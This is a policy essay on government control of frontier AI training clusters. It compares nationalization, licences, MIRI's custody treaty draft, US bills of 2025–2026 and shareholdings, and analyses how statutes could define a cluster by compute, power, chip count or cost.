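Private companies would face new rules on competition. Sitaraman and Pascal suggested that the government might separate cloud providers from model developers, much as American law once stopped railroads from owning the companies whose coal they carried. Cloud providers would also have to serve all customers on equal terms. A private company could still own the largest cluster in the world under these rules.

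Sitaraman and Pascal come closest to Hammond in their section on high-risk work. They wrote that if a dangerous superintelligence ever appears, it would be better for public employees to encounter it first, because it would probably be in a closed, classified facility and officials would have less commercial reason than a company to release it early. But public employees would encounter it first only if a public cluster produced it before companies did. Since Sitaraman and Pascal would let companies train models just as large, their argument supports excluding private training runs better than it supports the coexistence they proposed.

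The two also wanted the government to depend less on contractors. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood 2024) objected that they had ignored the Department of Energy's laboratories, where contractors such as UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge, have decades of experience working with computer companies. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman 2024) proposed using the same laboratories for AI. The laboratories have three of the world's fastest supercomputers and nearly 80 years of experience keeping nuclear secrets, and they could help several companies at once while protecting each one's intellectual property. Under Poneman's plan, companies would use government-owned computers, as they would at Hammond's Red sites, but would do so voluntarily.

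### Nationalization in Congress and in the debate of 2026

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a Department of Energy program to test advanced AI systems. The program would also develop options for government oversight in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization." The bill would not nationalize anything itself, and it does not specify whether the companies, the models or the clusters would be the target. It defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but this threshold determines which systems the department tests and is not tied to ownership.

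The subject became more prominent in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the military use of Anthropic's models. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sensed a fear of nationalization behind many of the public's questions to him. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that "nationalization" covers several powers. A government might want custody of a model, a say in its release, control over who can use it, or the final decision on what it does, and it could take any of these powers without buying chips.

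Calls for nationalization in 2026 have mostly been about companies. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies become national laboratories under democratic control if investors lost faith in them. Their proposal does not depend on the size of a training run. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman did not make nationalization conditional on financial failure. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI a "weapon of mass destruction" that the country cannot leave to a few oligarchs. He was reacting partly to a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it might kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

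Nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic would be a poor way to acquire frontier training clusters, since both rent most of theirs from companies such as Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. A government that took them over would get their models, staff and rental contracts.

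## Licences, custody and shareholdings as alternatives to government title

A government could gain considerable control over frontier AI without nationalizing a company or owning a cluster. In a 2024 essay, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the think tank Convergence Analysis called this "soft nationalization". They expected the US government to leave AI companies in private hands and gradually tighten its control over them. The term is convenient but vague, because it covers everything from a reporting rule to a government inspector in a data center. Comparing these arrangements with government title requires identifying which of an owner's powers each would transfer to the state.

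### An owner's powers

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights, which different people can hold. Six of them matter for a training cluster:

- Title includes the right to sell the machines.
- Possession is physical control of the site, which includes guarding the door and being able to cut the power.
- Operation is running the machines and choosing their jobs.
- Exclusion is deciding who else may use the cluster or, in the case of a state, who may have one at all.
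- A veto over uses is the right to forbid particular jobs without running anything.
- Income is the rent or profit that the machines earn.

Companies already divide these powers among themselves. At New Carlisle, Amazon has title and collects the rent, while Anthropic decides which models to train.

Which powers a government needs depends on what it wants. To stop a dangerous training run, it needs a veto and some way to enforce it, but not the income from the cluster. To keep foreign spies away from a model's weights, it needs possession of the site, or at least authority over its security. Hammond wanted the state to learn about future models before companies built them, which requires some say in how the cluster is run. To share AI profits with the public, the government needs only income.

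Title still has value because an owner keeps every power that no law or contract has removed. A licensing agency has only the powers in its statute, and a company can usually challenge its decisions in court. If a new danger appears that the statute doesn't cover, the agency may have to wait for Congress, while an owner can switch the machines off. That seems the best reason to prefer title to the alternatives, though title is also by far the most expensive option.

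### Custody in the MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a custody plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present knowledge. The treaty would stop everyone from building it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would apply the rules.

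Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, if links between the machines carried more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner had networked them to work on the same job.

Governments would first have to find the existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers. They would then consolidate the chips in monitored facilities. A large data center could presumably become one where it stands, while the owner of a few dozen chips would have to move them. Scher and colleagues rejected a voluntary scheme because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

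This arrangement does not require a change of title. Owners could keep using their chips to run existing models, and presumably to earn money from them. But inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first, because nobody can yet check reliably from a distance what a chip is doing. The plan is to replace some of this inspection later with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

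The veto depends on the size of the training run. The draft would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval, have to accept monitoring, and be limited to techniques on an official list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP, because otherwise a developer could keep improving an old frontier model in stages.

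The limit on chips is meant to enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, they would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or half that in 8-bit arithmetic. An illegal run of that size on unmonitored chips would therefore be impractically slow. The chip limit protects the lower threshold much less, because the same sixteen unmonitored chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days.

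The draft would apply custody far more widely than any of the ownership proposals. A single rack at Fairwater would exceed its limit, and Colossus 2 is about 90,000 times larger than the biggest cluster it would leave unmonitored. The draft would cover many universities and small companies.

A frontier-only version could keep the inspectors and raise the chip limit to, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents. But an unmonitored cluster just below that limit could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so the compute threshold for banned training runs would have to rise too. Such a cluster could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and a threshold much below that would be hard to enforce. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025, took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Custody of the largest sites alone therefore can't support anything like the halt that MIRI wants, though it could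 support a rule that the very largest runs need permission.

The draft also binds governments, which could stop training runs above the limit but could not conduct their own. The MAGIC proposal also set its limit at 10^24 FLOP, but allowed larger runs inside MAGIC's own facility. Scher and colleagues would ban them everywhere, although a jointly monitored development project is among their possible conditions for eventually lifting the ban.

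The treaty's proponents acknowledge two weaknesses of leaving the machines intact. The first is that a country that abandoned the treaty would still have its chips and could start a large run quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled industry might take a decade or more. The second is that governments could abuse a system that centralizes AI hardware and tracks researchers. The proponents reply that superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people would be a worse threat to freedom. This reply depends on the belief that superintelligence is coming soon, and someone who doubts that would see mostly the drawbacks.

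### Licences for data centers

A licence leaves the owner in possession but makes ownership or use conditional. Microsoft's May 2023 paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed licensing the most capable models and requiring developers to build and deploy them in licensed AI data centers. To get a licence, a data center operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps follow export controls. Operators would also have to know who their customers were, much as banks do.

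That last condition matters when the owner rents out the cluster. A licence for New Carlisle would bind Amazon, and would affect its tenant, Anthropic, only through the conditions that Amazon had to impose. Microsoft was proposing a rule that it was well placed to meet, much as Hammond feared about licensing in general.

Model bills from 2024 would have gone further and required a government permit for the hardware cluster. One came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Of all the alternatives, a cluster permit comes closest to the plant licences of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. With a high enough size cutoff, it would cover the same facilities as state ownership. The state would gain the power to exclude and, through the permit's conditions, a veto. It would forgo the income from ownership but would not have to pay for the chips.

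*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes regulating the facility indirectly, through rules for developers and their training runs. Belfield expected these rules to tighten over time. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting, as is required for rocket launches. They would also have to meet rising security standards. No AI company at the time met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, so none could reliably keep out criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

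Auditors would watch the largest data centers for unreported runs. In one scheme Belfield described, an auditor sends a coded question to chips chosen at random. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is working on.

Under Belfield's scheme, a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. The rule would apply to the developer, but the government would enforce it through the cluster. This would be far cheaper than buying the cluster, and it should work about as well for as long as a frontier run needs an enormous number of chips in places that auditors know about. Belfield himself said the scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms became much more efficient or if developers could spread training across many sites. Either change would also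 weaken the case for state ownership of the largest sites.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Congress has so far shown more interest in developers and models than in buildings. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 did not specify a form of oversight. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, it would give the Department of Energy 360 days to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, which could include licensing, monitoring or a new agency. The bills of 2026 are more specific. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

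Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the checking. It would not require a licence to own a cluster of any size. A release licence also comes late, because the model already exists when a company applies, and a thief could have copied its weights by then. If approval is only for release, a company could use the model internally without it.

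The FRONTIER Act mainly regulates the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original July version set duties that varied with company size, including outside audits and incident reports. Under an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, only companies with revenue above $50 million would have counted as "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

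*What They're Saying*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, quotes Hammond praising the July version of the bill for concentrating on "the handful of companies pushing the frontier" and leaving everyone else alone. His earlier plan for government-owned training sites made the same distinction. His support for the bill doesn't prove that he gave up that plan, but it suggests that a policy can have a small scope, which is much of the appeal of frontier-only ownership, without government ownership.

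Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are drafting the SAFE AI Act, which would apply to both developers and models. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

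The SAFE draft also comes closest to controlling clusters. As Hashim and colleagues point out, it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input, so CAISI could presumably cap the computation in a company's training runs, wherever the machines were and whoever owned them. That would be a stronger veto than a permit for one building, because the company couldn't avoid it by renting elsewhere. However, most of the act would take 18 months to come into force, which is a long time given how fast the largest sites have been growing.

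Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The magazine Reason reported in November that the ban would extend to systems with certain "precursor" traits. Because the ban applies to a kind of system, it needs no size cutoff in principle, but the department would still have to find out who was building such a system, and the large clusters would be the natural place to look.

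None of these bills would give the government title to a machine, and according to published accounts, none would license a data center as such.

### Shares in AI companies

Proposals in 2026 for federal stakes in AI companies are mostly relevant to the sixth power, income. If AI makes a few companies extremely rich, a public shareholding would give taxpayers part of the gain. In August 2025, the federal government agreed to take about a tenth of Intel, a chipmaker in the AI supply chain, largely in return for subsidies that Congress had already provided.

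A shareholder owns part of a company, and the company owns the machines. Shareholders elect directors, the directors appoint managers, and the managers decide how to use the chips. A government with a tenth of the votes can be outvoted when directors are elected. The US government took no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes through a special class of shares, so the government could buy a large part of the company's ordinary stock and still be outvoted.

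A government buying shares would also have to choose which company to invest in. A stake in Anthropic would include no part of New Carlisle, while a stake in Amazon would include it along with warehouses, delivery vans and many ordinary data centers. Shares can't be limited to machines above a size cutoff unless the company first puts those machines into a separate subsidiary.

A special share can give a government control over some of a company's decisions. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions, such as closing American plants. A golden share in Microsoft could in theory require federal consent for any training run above a set size at Fairwater. However, the control would come from the share's terms, and the government could set the same terms in a licence without holding any stock.

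Income from a shareholding might make the government a worse regulator. If the Treasury owned a fifth of a developer, it would lose money by blocking the developer's best model. State ownership of a cluster creates a milder form of this conflict if the state rents out the machines. A licensing agency that earns nothing from the industry avoids the problem.

### Whether domestic computing power is the right target

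Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in 2025 that domestic controls on computing power are a poor tool for governing AI. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law should instead single out companies, for example by how much they spend on AI research and development. A training threshold applies to one model at a time, and the computation used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to what it can do. Many of the risks also depend on a company's overall conduct, including how well it guards its secrets and how it uses its models internally. If Ball is right, a state that bought the largest clusters would still know too little about the companies using them.

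The usual reply is that regulators can know the amount of computation before training, but often learn what a model can do only afterwards, when someone may already have stolen it. Belfield gave this reply while agreeing that it would be more direct to regulate dangerous capabilities. A rule based on spending also works before training, so the reply is better against rules about capabilities than against Ball's proposal. The stronger argument against Ball's proposal is that a company can evade it by hiding or relabelling spending in its accounts. A secret project may have no accounts that a regulator can see, but it still needs chips and electricity.

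The two positions can be combined fairly easily, since Ball's argument is mainly about whom the rules should cover, while the case for hardware is strongest on enforcement. Belfield's plan already sets rules for developers and uses access to chips as the sanction. Even MIRI doesn't rely on hardware alone. Scher and colleagues would also ban some research into better algorithms, since developers could otherwise use them to make up for the missing chips. The ban would seriously restrict scientific freedom, as they admit, and buying clusters would not remove the need for it.

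The table lists what the state would hold under each instrument.

| Instrument | Attaches to | Title | Possession | Operation | Exclusion | Veto over uses | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government title | Facility | Yes | Yes | Directly or through a contractor | Only its own machines, unless the law also bars private ones | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI custody (Scher and colleagues) | Groups of over 16 H100-equivalents | No | Inspectors on site | No | Yes | Training above 10^22 FLOP | No |
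| Data center licence or cluster permit | Facility | No | No | No | Yes | Through conditions | No |
| Approval of training runs (Belfield) | Developer and training run | No | Audits | No | Through access to chips | Frontier training and release | No |
| MONITOR Act | Model | No | No | No | No | Release | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Mainly developer | No | No | No | No | Dangerous models | No |
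| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer and model | No | No, but evaluators inside companies | No | No | Release, internal use and pace of development | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Kind of system | No | No | No | No | Superintelligence | No |
| Ordinary minority shares | Company | No | No | No | No | No | In part |
| Golden share | Company | No | No | No | No | Decisions named in its terms | No |

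## How to define a computing cluster in law

Whether a government buys clusters, licenses them or puts inspectors in them, the law has to define which machines it covers. The existing American definitions come from rules with much milder consequences, mostly reporting duties. A reporting rule can be a little vague, because a company that falls under it by accident only has to do some paperwork. Under an ownership rule with the same wording, the company could lose several billion dollars of hardware, so it would have good reason to dispute the definition in court or build a cluster that falls just outside it.

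### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order on AI of October 30, 2023 set out the best-known definition. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
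- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- Their "theoretical maximum" speed "for training AI" was 10^20 operations a second, in either integer or floating-point arithmetic.

The location condition gives the government one address to record and one place to inspect. It also stops a cloud company's worldwide fleet from counting as a single cluster. But linked sites count separately, however closely they are connected, and the order left unclear whether two buildings on one campus were one data center or two.

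The networking condition distinguishes machines that can train one model together from machines that are only housed in the same building. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even with no cable between them. Without that word, an owner could argue that the machines were not connected, since no large network joins every machine directly to every other. The order did not specify what had to exceed 100 gigabits a second, which could be one cable, all the traffic leaving a server, or the link between two halls.

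The capacity condition uses the theoretical maximum so that an agency can calculate it from the number of chips and the manufacturer's specifications. An owner can't fall below the threshold by running the chips inefficiently or leaving half of them idle. The 1946 Act used a plant's potential production rate in the same way.

The words "for training AI" are harder to interpret, because they could limit the definition either to operations useful for training or to clusters intended for training. On the second reading, an owner could avoid the law by using the cluster to serve customers for a while. An ownership law would need the first reading, since the same chips can go back to training the next day.

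Even on the better reading, the definition covers some machines it should not. A site that only runs finished models would count if it had enough chips and a fast network, as would a large scientific supercomputer with AI chips. The definition misses an owner who divides one hall into several separate networks, each below 10^20, although reconnecting them later might take little more than cables and switches. It also misses small clusters that train dangerous specialized models. The order addressed this danger by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26, but it set no lower threshold for the clusters that could train them.

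Some of the conditions are much easier to check from outside than others. Satellite images can show the building, and its power supply roughly indicates its capacity. Satellites can't show the speed of the internal network, so checking that condition requires an inspection, or at least purchase records.

The order used the same definition in a planned rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, a model counted only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the definition. A foreign customer could therefore rent a cluster at 90 percent of the cutoff, finish the same run in about a tenth more time, and stay outside the rule.

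### The Commerce Department's proposal

The order's definition was meant to be temporary. It applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own, which the department was then supposed to update regularly. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a version in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024, with several changes:

| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
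| Location | A single data center | No condition |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity | "of" 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Multiplying two numbers and adding a third | Not mentioned | Two operations |

Each of the last two rows can change the result by a factor of two. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a table of numbers, and manufacturers often advertise the speed with the shortcut turned on. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a German university computing service, an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity and half as many without it. The rule on multiplying and adding matters because AI training consists mostly of those two steps combined, and counting each combined step as one operation instead of two would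 halve every chip's rating.

The proposal fixed the problem of split sites by dropping the location condition, but without it, all of a company's data centers could arguably be one cluster if the lines between them count as "data center networking". Cloud companies already use lines much faster than 300 gigabits a second for this. Such a broad definition would hardly matter for a quarterly report, but under an ownership law the state could end up with all of Amazon's AI chips instead of one site in Indiana.

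The rule also changed who had to report. It covered American citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under American law, including their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. An American company's cluster in Norway would therefore count, but a foreign corporation that ran a cluster in Texas without an American subsidiary seems to fall outside the definition. An ownership law would more sensibly depend on where the machines are, since a government cannot easily take title to those in another country.

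Companies would have had to report every quarter on any covered cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau expected that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying. The six-month notice would let a government that wanted to own clusters intervene before a company had installed the chips.

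The rule never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* recounts that President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and the policy database AGORA still lists the Commerce Department's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed but not enacted. The bureau had already collected some of the information through a mandatory survey in January 2024. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness that lets the president demand information from companies. That law still exists, so a later administration could presumably bring the reporting rule back without Congress, but the power to demand information about a cluster does not include the power to own it.

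Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues also used the definition in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced that December, with the same figures of 10^20 operations a second and 100 gigabits. The bill defines a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with that capacity, "including those connected by" fast networking. The word "including" makes the network an example rather than a requirement. A building full of unconnected servers could therefore count, so the definition no longer picks out training clusters. The bill expired with that Congress a few weeks later.

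### Converting the cutoff into chips and days

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster at the order's cutoff has:

**10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 chips**

At 40 percent utilization, the training-time formula gives the time that those chips need for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the order also required developers to report their models:

**10^26 / (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days**

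The order's two thresholds fit together fairly well, since a cluster that just met the threshold for clusters could reach the threshold for training runs in a month. If the run and the cluster shrink in proportion, the time stays the same. One thousand H100s finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The same run would take about five years on 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

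The difficulty is that a chip has no single speed. It works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits (binary digits), at some cost in precision. Developers once trained mainly in 16-bit arithmetic, but newer chips also have fast 8-bit and 4-bit modes for training. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists the speeds of Nvidia's current Rubin chip in each format. Here is how many chips it takes to reach 10^20 operations a second:

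| Chip | Number format | Peak operations per second | Chips at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 51,000 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 5,700 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 2,900 |

The number format determines whether a company reaches the cutoff with 2,900 Rubin chips, which fit in about 40 racks, or needs nearly nine times as many. The order counted "integer or floating-point" operations, meaning arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers that can have fractions and a very wide range of sizes. This widens the range further, because Rubin is slow at 8-bit integer arithmetic and a cluster measured that way would need 400,000 chips to qualify.

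The Commerce Department settled how to treat sparsity and how to count multiplying and adding, but it did not settle which number format to count, and that choice has a much larger effect. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format that works for training. On that reading, the definition would now cover many companies that are not usually considered frontier developers. If the agency instead counted only 16-bit operations, an owner could keep just under 25,000 Rubin chips and train in 4-bit. At 40 percent utilization, that cluster would finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three days.

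American export controls already deal with a similar problem by using "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation and takes the highest result across number formats. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. A Rubin scores 64,000 in 16-bit and 140,000 in both 8-bit and 4-bit, so its rating is 140,000. A cutoff equal to 100,000 H100s would be about 11,300 Rubin chips, whatever format the owner used.

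This is a big improvement, and an ownership law should probably copy it. It still assumes, by convention rather than measurement, that a 4-bit operation is worth exactly half an 8-bit one in training. If that turned out to be badly wrong, somebody would have to revise the conversion. The executive order left such revisions to the Secretary of Commerce. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy only propose a new definition, which would need a joint resolution of Congress. That would protect companies from a sudden reinterpretation, but it seems far too slow to keep up with changes in number formats.

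### Electric power and cooling

The data center bills of 2026 are mostly based on electricity use rather than the number of computing operations. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, in March. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers on their neighbors.

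S. 4214 defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as everything that one company and its affiliates own or operate on one site, or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it is used for "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". The second is that its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it can either deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

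The rack and cooling conditions are meant to exclude ordinary data centers. AI chips run hot and builders pack them closely. Microsoft's racks in Atlanta draw seven times the bill's minimum. According to Andy Sun's notes on Nvidia systems, even one older server with eight B200 chips draws about 14.3 kilowatts, so two in a rack meet the minimum. An owner could get around the equipment test by putting one air-cooled server in each rack. This would take more floor space and longer cables, and the bill would probably still cover the facility because it would be using AI "at scale".

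Some facilities that have nothing to do with AI would qualify as AI data centers. A Bitcoin mine that draws more than 20 megawatts and cools its machines in tanks of liquid meets the equipment test, and so does a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting. The bill also combines everything under one owner or operator, "regardless of whether the site is a single-occupant or multi-occupant facility". A landlord with fifty small tenants could therefore be treated as having an AI data center without having any large cluster. These mistakes are tolerable for a pause on construction, but a state that took ownership on the same basis would acquire many machines it had no reason to own.

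The use test could cover too much for an ownership law, because "at scale" has no definition. A court could read it to include a medium-sized company's chatbot.

Power is the easiest measure to check from outside. A utility knows how much electricity it delivers, and cooling equipment is visible from above. S. 4214 would also let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. Inspectors would not need to understand the cluster's internal network, because it is irrelevant to the bill.

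Power measures how much electricity a cluster uses, which is an imperfect guide to how much it computes. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Amazon's New Carlisle site uses 1.27. A limit of 20 megawatts therefore allows about 24,000 H100-equivalents with the hardware at Colossus 2 but only 16,000 with Amazon's, before any allowance for cooling. Such a limit favors whoever has the most efficient chips, which is odd if the aim is to control the most capable clusters.

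Other federal texts set different thresholds. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, which the law firm King & Spalding describes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), would require every data center of 25 megawatts or more to disclose its electricity and water use, whether or not it does any AI work. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, applies to projects with more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI. Companies want to qualify because the order offers quicker permits, so its definition has not been tested much against attempts to avoid it.

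The table shows roughly the largest cluster that could stay below each of these cutoffs if all the electricity went to chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 and developers trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization.

| Rule | Cutoff | H100-equivalents | Days for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | 51,000 | 29 |
| S. 4214, equipment test | 20 MW | 24,000 | 62 |
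| S. 5054, disclosure | 25 MW | 30,000 | 49 |
| July 2025 permitting order | 100 MW | 118,000 | 12 |

In practice, the clusters under the three power limits would be smaller because cooling and other overhead use some of the electricity. All four limits are far below the current frontier. Even the smallest of the five sites in Epoch AI's ranking has about fifteen times the capacity at which the executive order applied.

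### Counting chips

A law could instead define a cluster by its number of chips. This is simple to explain, and an inspector on site can check the number by opening racks and reading serial numbers. Sales records also help, because so few companies make the chips. Without access to the building, an agency has to estimate the number from power and the likely type of chip.

A chip count is flawed because it treats old and new chips alike. One Rubin does the 16-bit work of about four H100s, so a limit of 100,000 chips would cover a cluster of 100,000 old chips but miss a much more powerful cluster of 90,000 new ones. Counting in H100-equivalents fixes this, but the law then has to choose a number format again.

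What counts as one chip is also unclear. A modern GPU package can contain several dies, which are separate pieces of silicon. Sun notes that Nvidia began counting each die as a GPU with Rubin, yet Wccftech's specifications list 72 GPUs for the Rubin rack, which is the number of packages. Counting dies would give 144. If a statute left "GPU" undefined, a change in marketing could double or halve the number of chips a company legally owned.

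The Romney bill defined the relevant chips by their export-control class instead of calling them "GPUs", so the definition can include Google's and Amazon's designs. The tax provisions in Warner's S. 5054 are less careful. They define an "AI data center" as a qualifying facility with at least one GPU, if at least 20 percent of the facility is used for AI. King & Spalding point out that the bill does not explain how to calculate the 20 percent. It could be measured by floor space, electricity, chips or hours of use, and a company could choose whichever gave the lowest figure.

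### Cost and revenue

The law could define a cluster by the cost of its hardware, which would separate a handful of giant projects from everyone else. At the price of the original Colossus, about $35,000 per chip with supporting equipment, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs $3.5 billion. But a cost threshold would cover a company that overpaid and miss one that bought the same machines second-hand. Outsiders would also struggle to check it, because corporate accounts rarely show spending on a single site, and different firms may own the building, the chips and the power plant.

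Lawmakers have more often used cost thresholds for models than for clusters. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Using market prices would have prevented developers from avoiding the law by getting discounted computing from a partner. The bill would also have had a state agency update the definition every year from 2027.

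The cost test also depends on the number format. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, it would cost $139 million, over California's limit. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same run would take half as long and cost about $69 million, so the model would not have been covered.

Revenue is even less closely tied to what a cluster can do. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that an earlier federal draft with only a revenue test would have missed a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. The FRONTIER Act's basic duties apply regardless of revenue, and its higher tiers also depend on spending on AI development, however it is accounted for. That works reasonably well for deciding which developers have to hire auditors, but not for deciding which building to buy, since a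 developer's spending may go to rented clusters in five states.

### The size of the training run

Most American frontier AI bills define the model by the computation used to train it and do not mention the facility. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the same figure of 10^26 operations in recent state laws and in the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the executive order inspired the high thresholds in American bills. These bills have therefore drawn on the model part of the order's definition much more than the cluster part.

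CSIS, a Washington think tank, also describes these thresholds as "floating-point operations per second", an easy mistake that would be serious in a statute. A cluster running at 10^26 operations per second would be about 34,000 times as fast as Colossus 2.

A definition based on the training run has to specify which computation counts and when the rule applies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would count the original run together with any later "substantial modification", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by dividing one big run into a small one followed by heavy post-training. No run has used 10^26 operations on its first day, so a rule that looked only at the completed total would not apply until the model already existed and could be stolen. California's enacted law, as reproduced by CounselStack, avoids this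 by covering computing power that the developer "has used, or intends to use".

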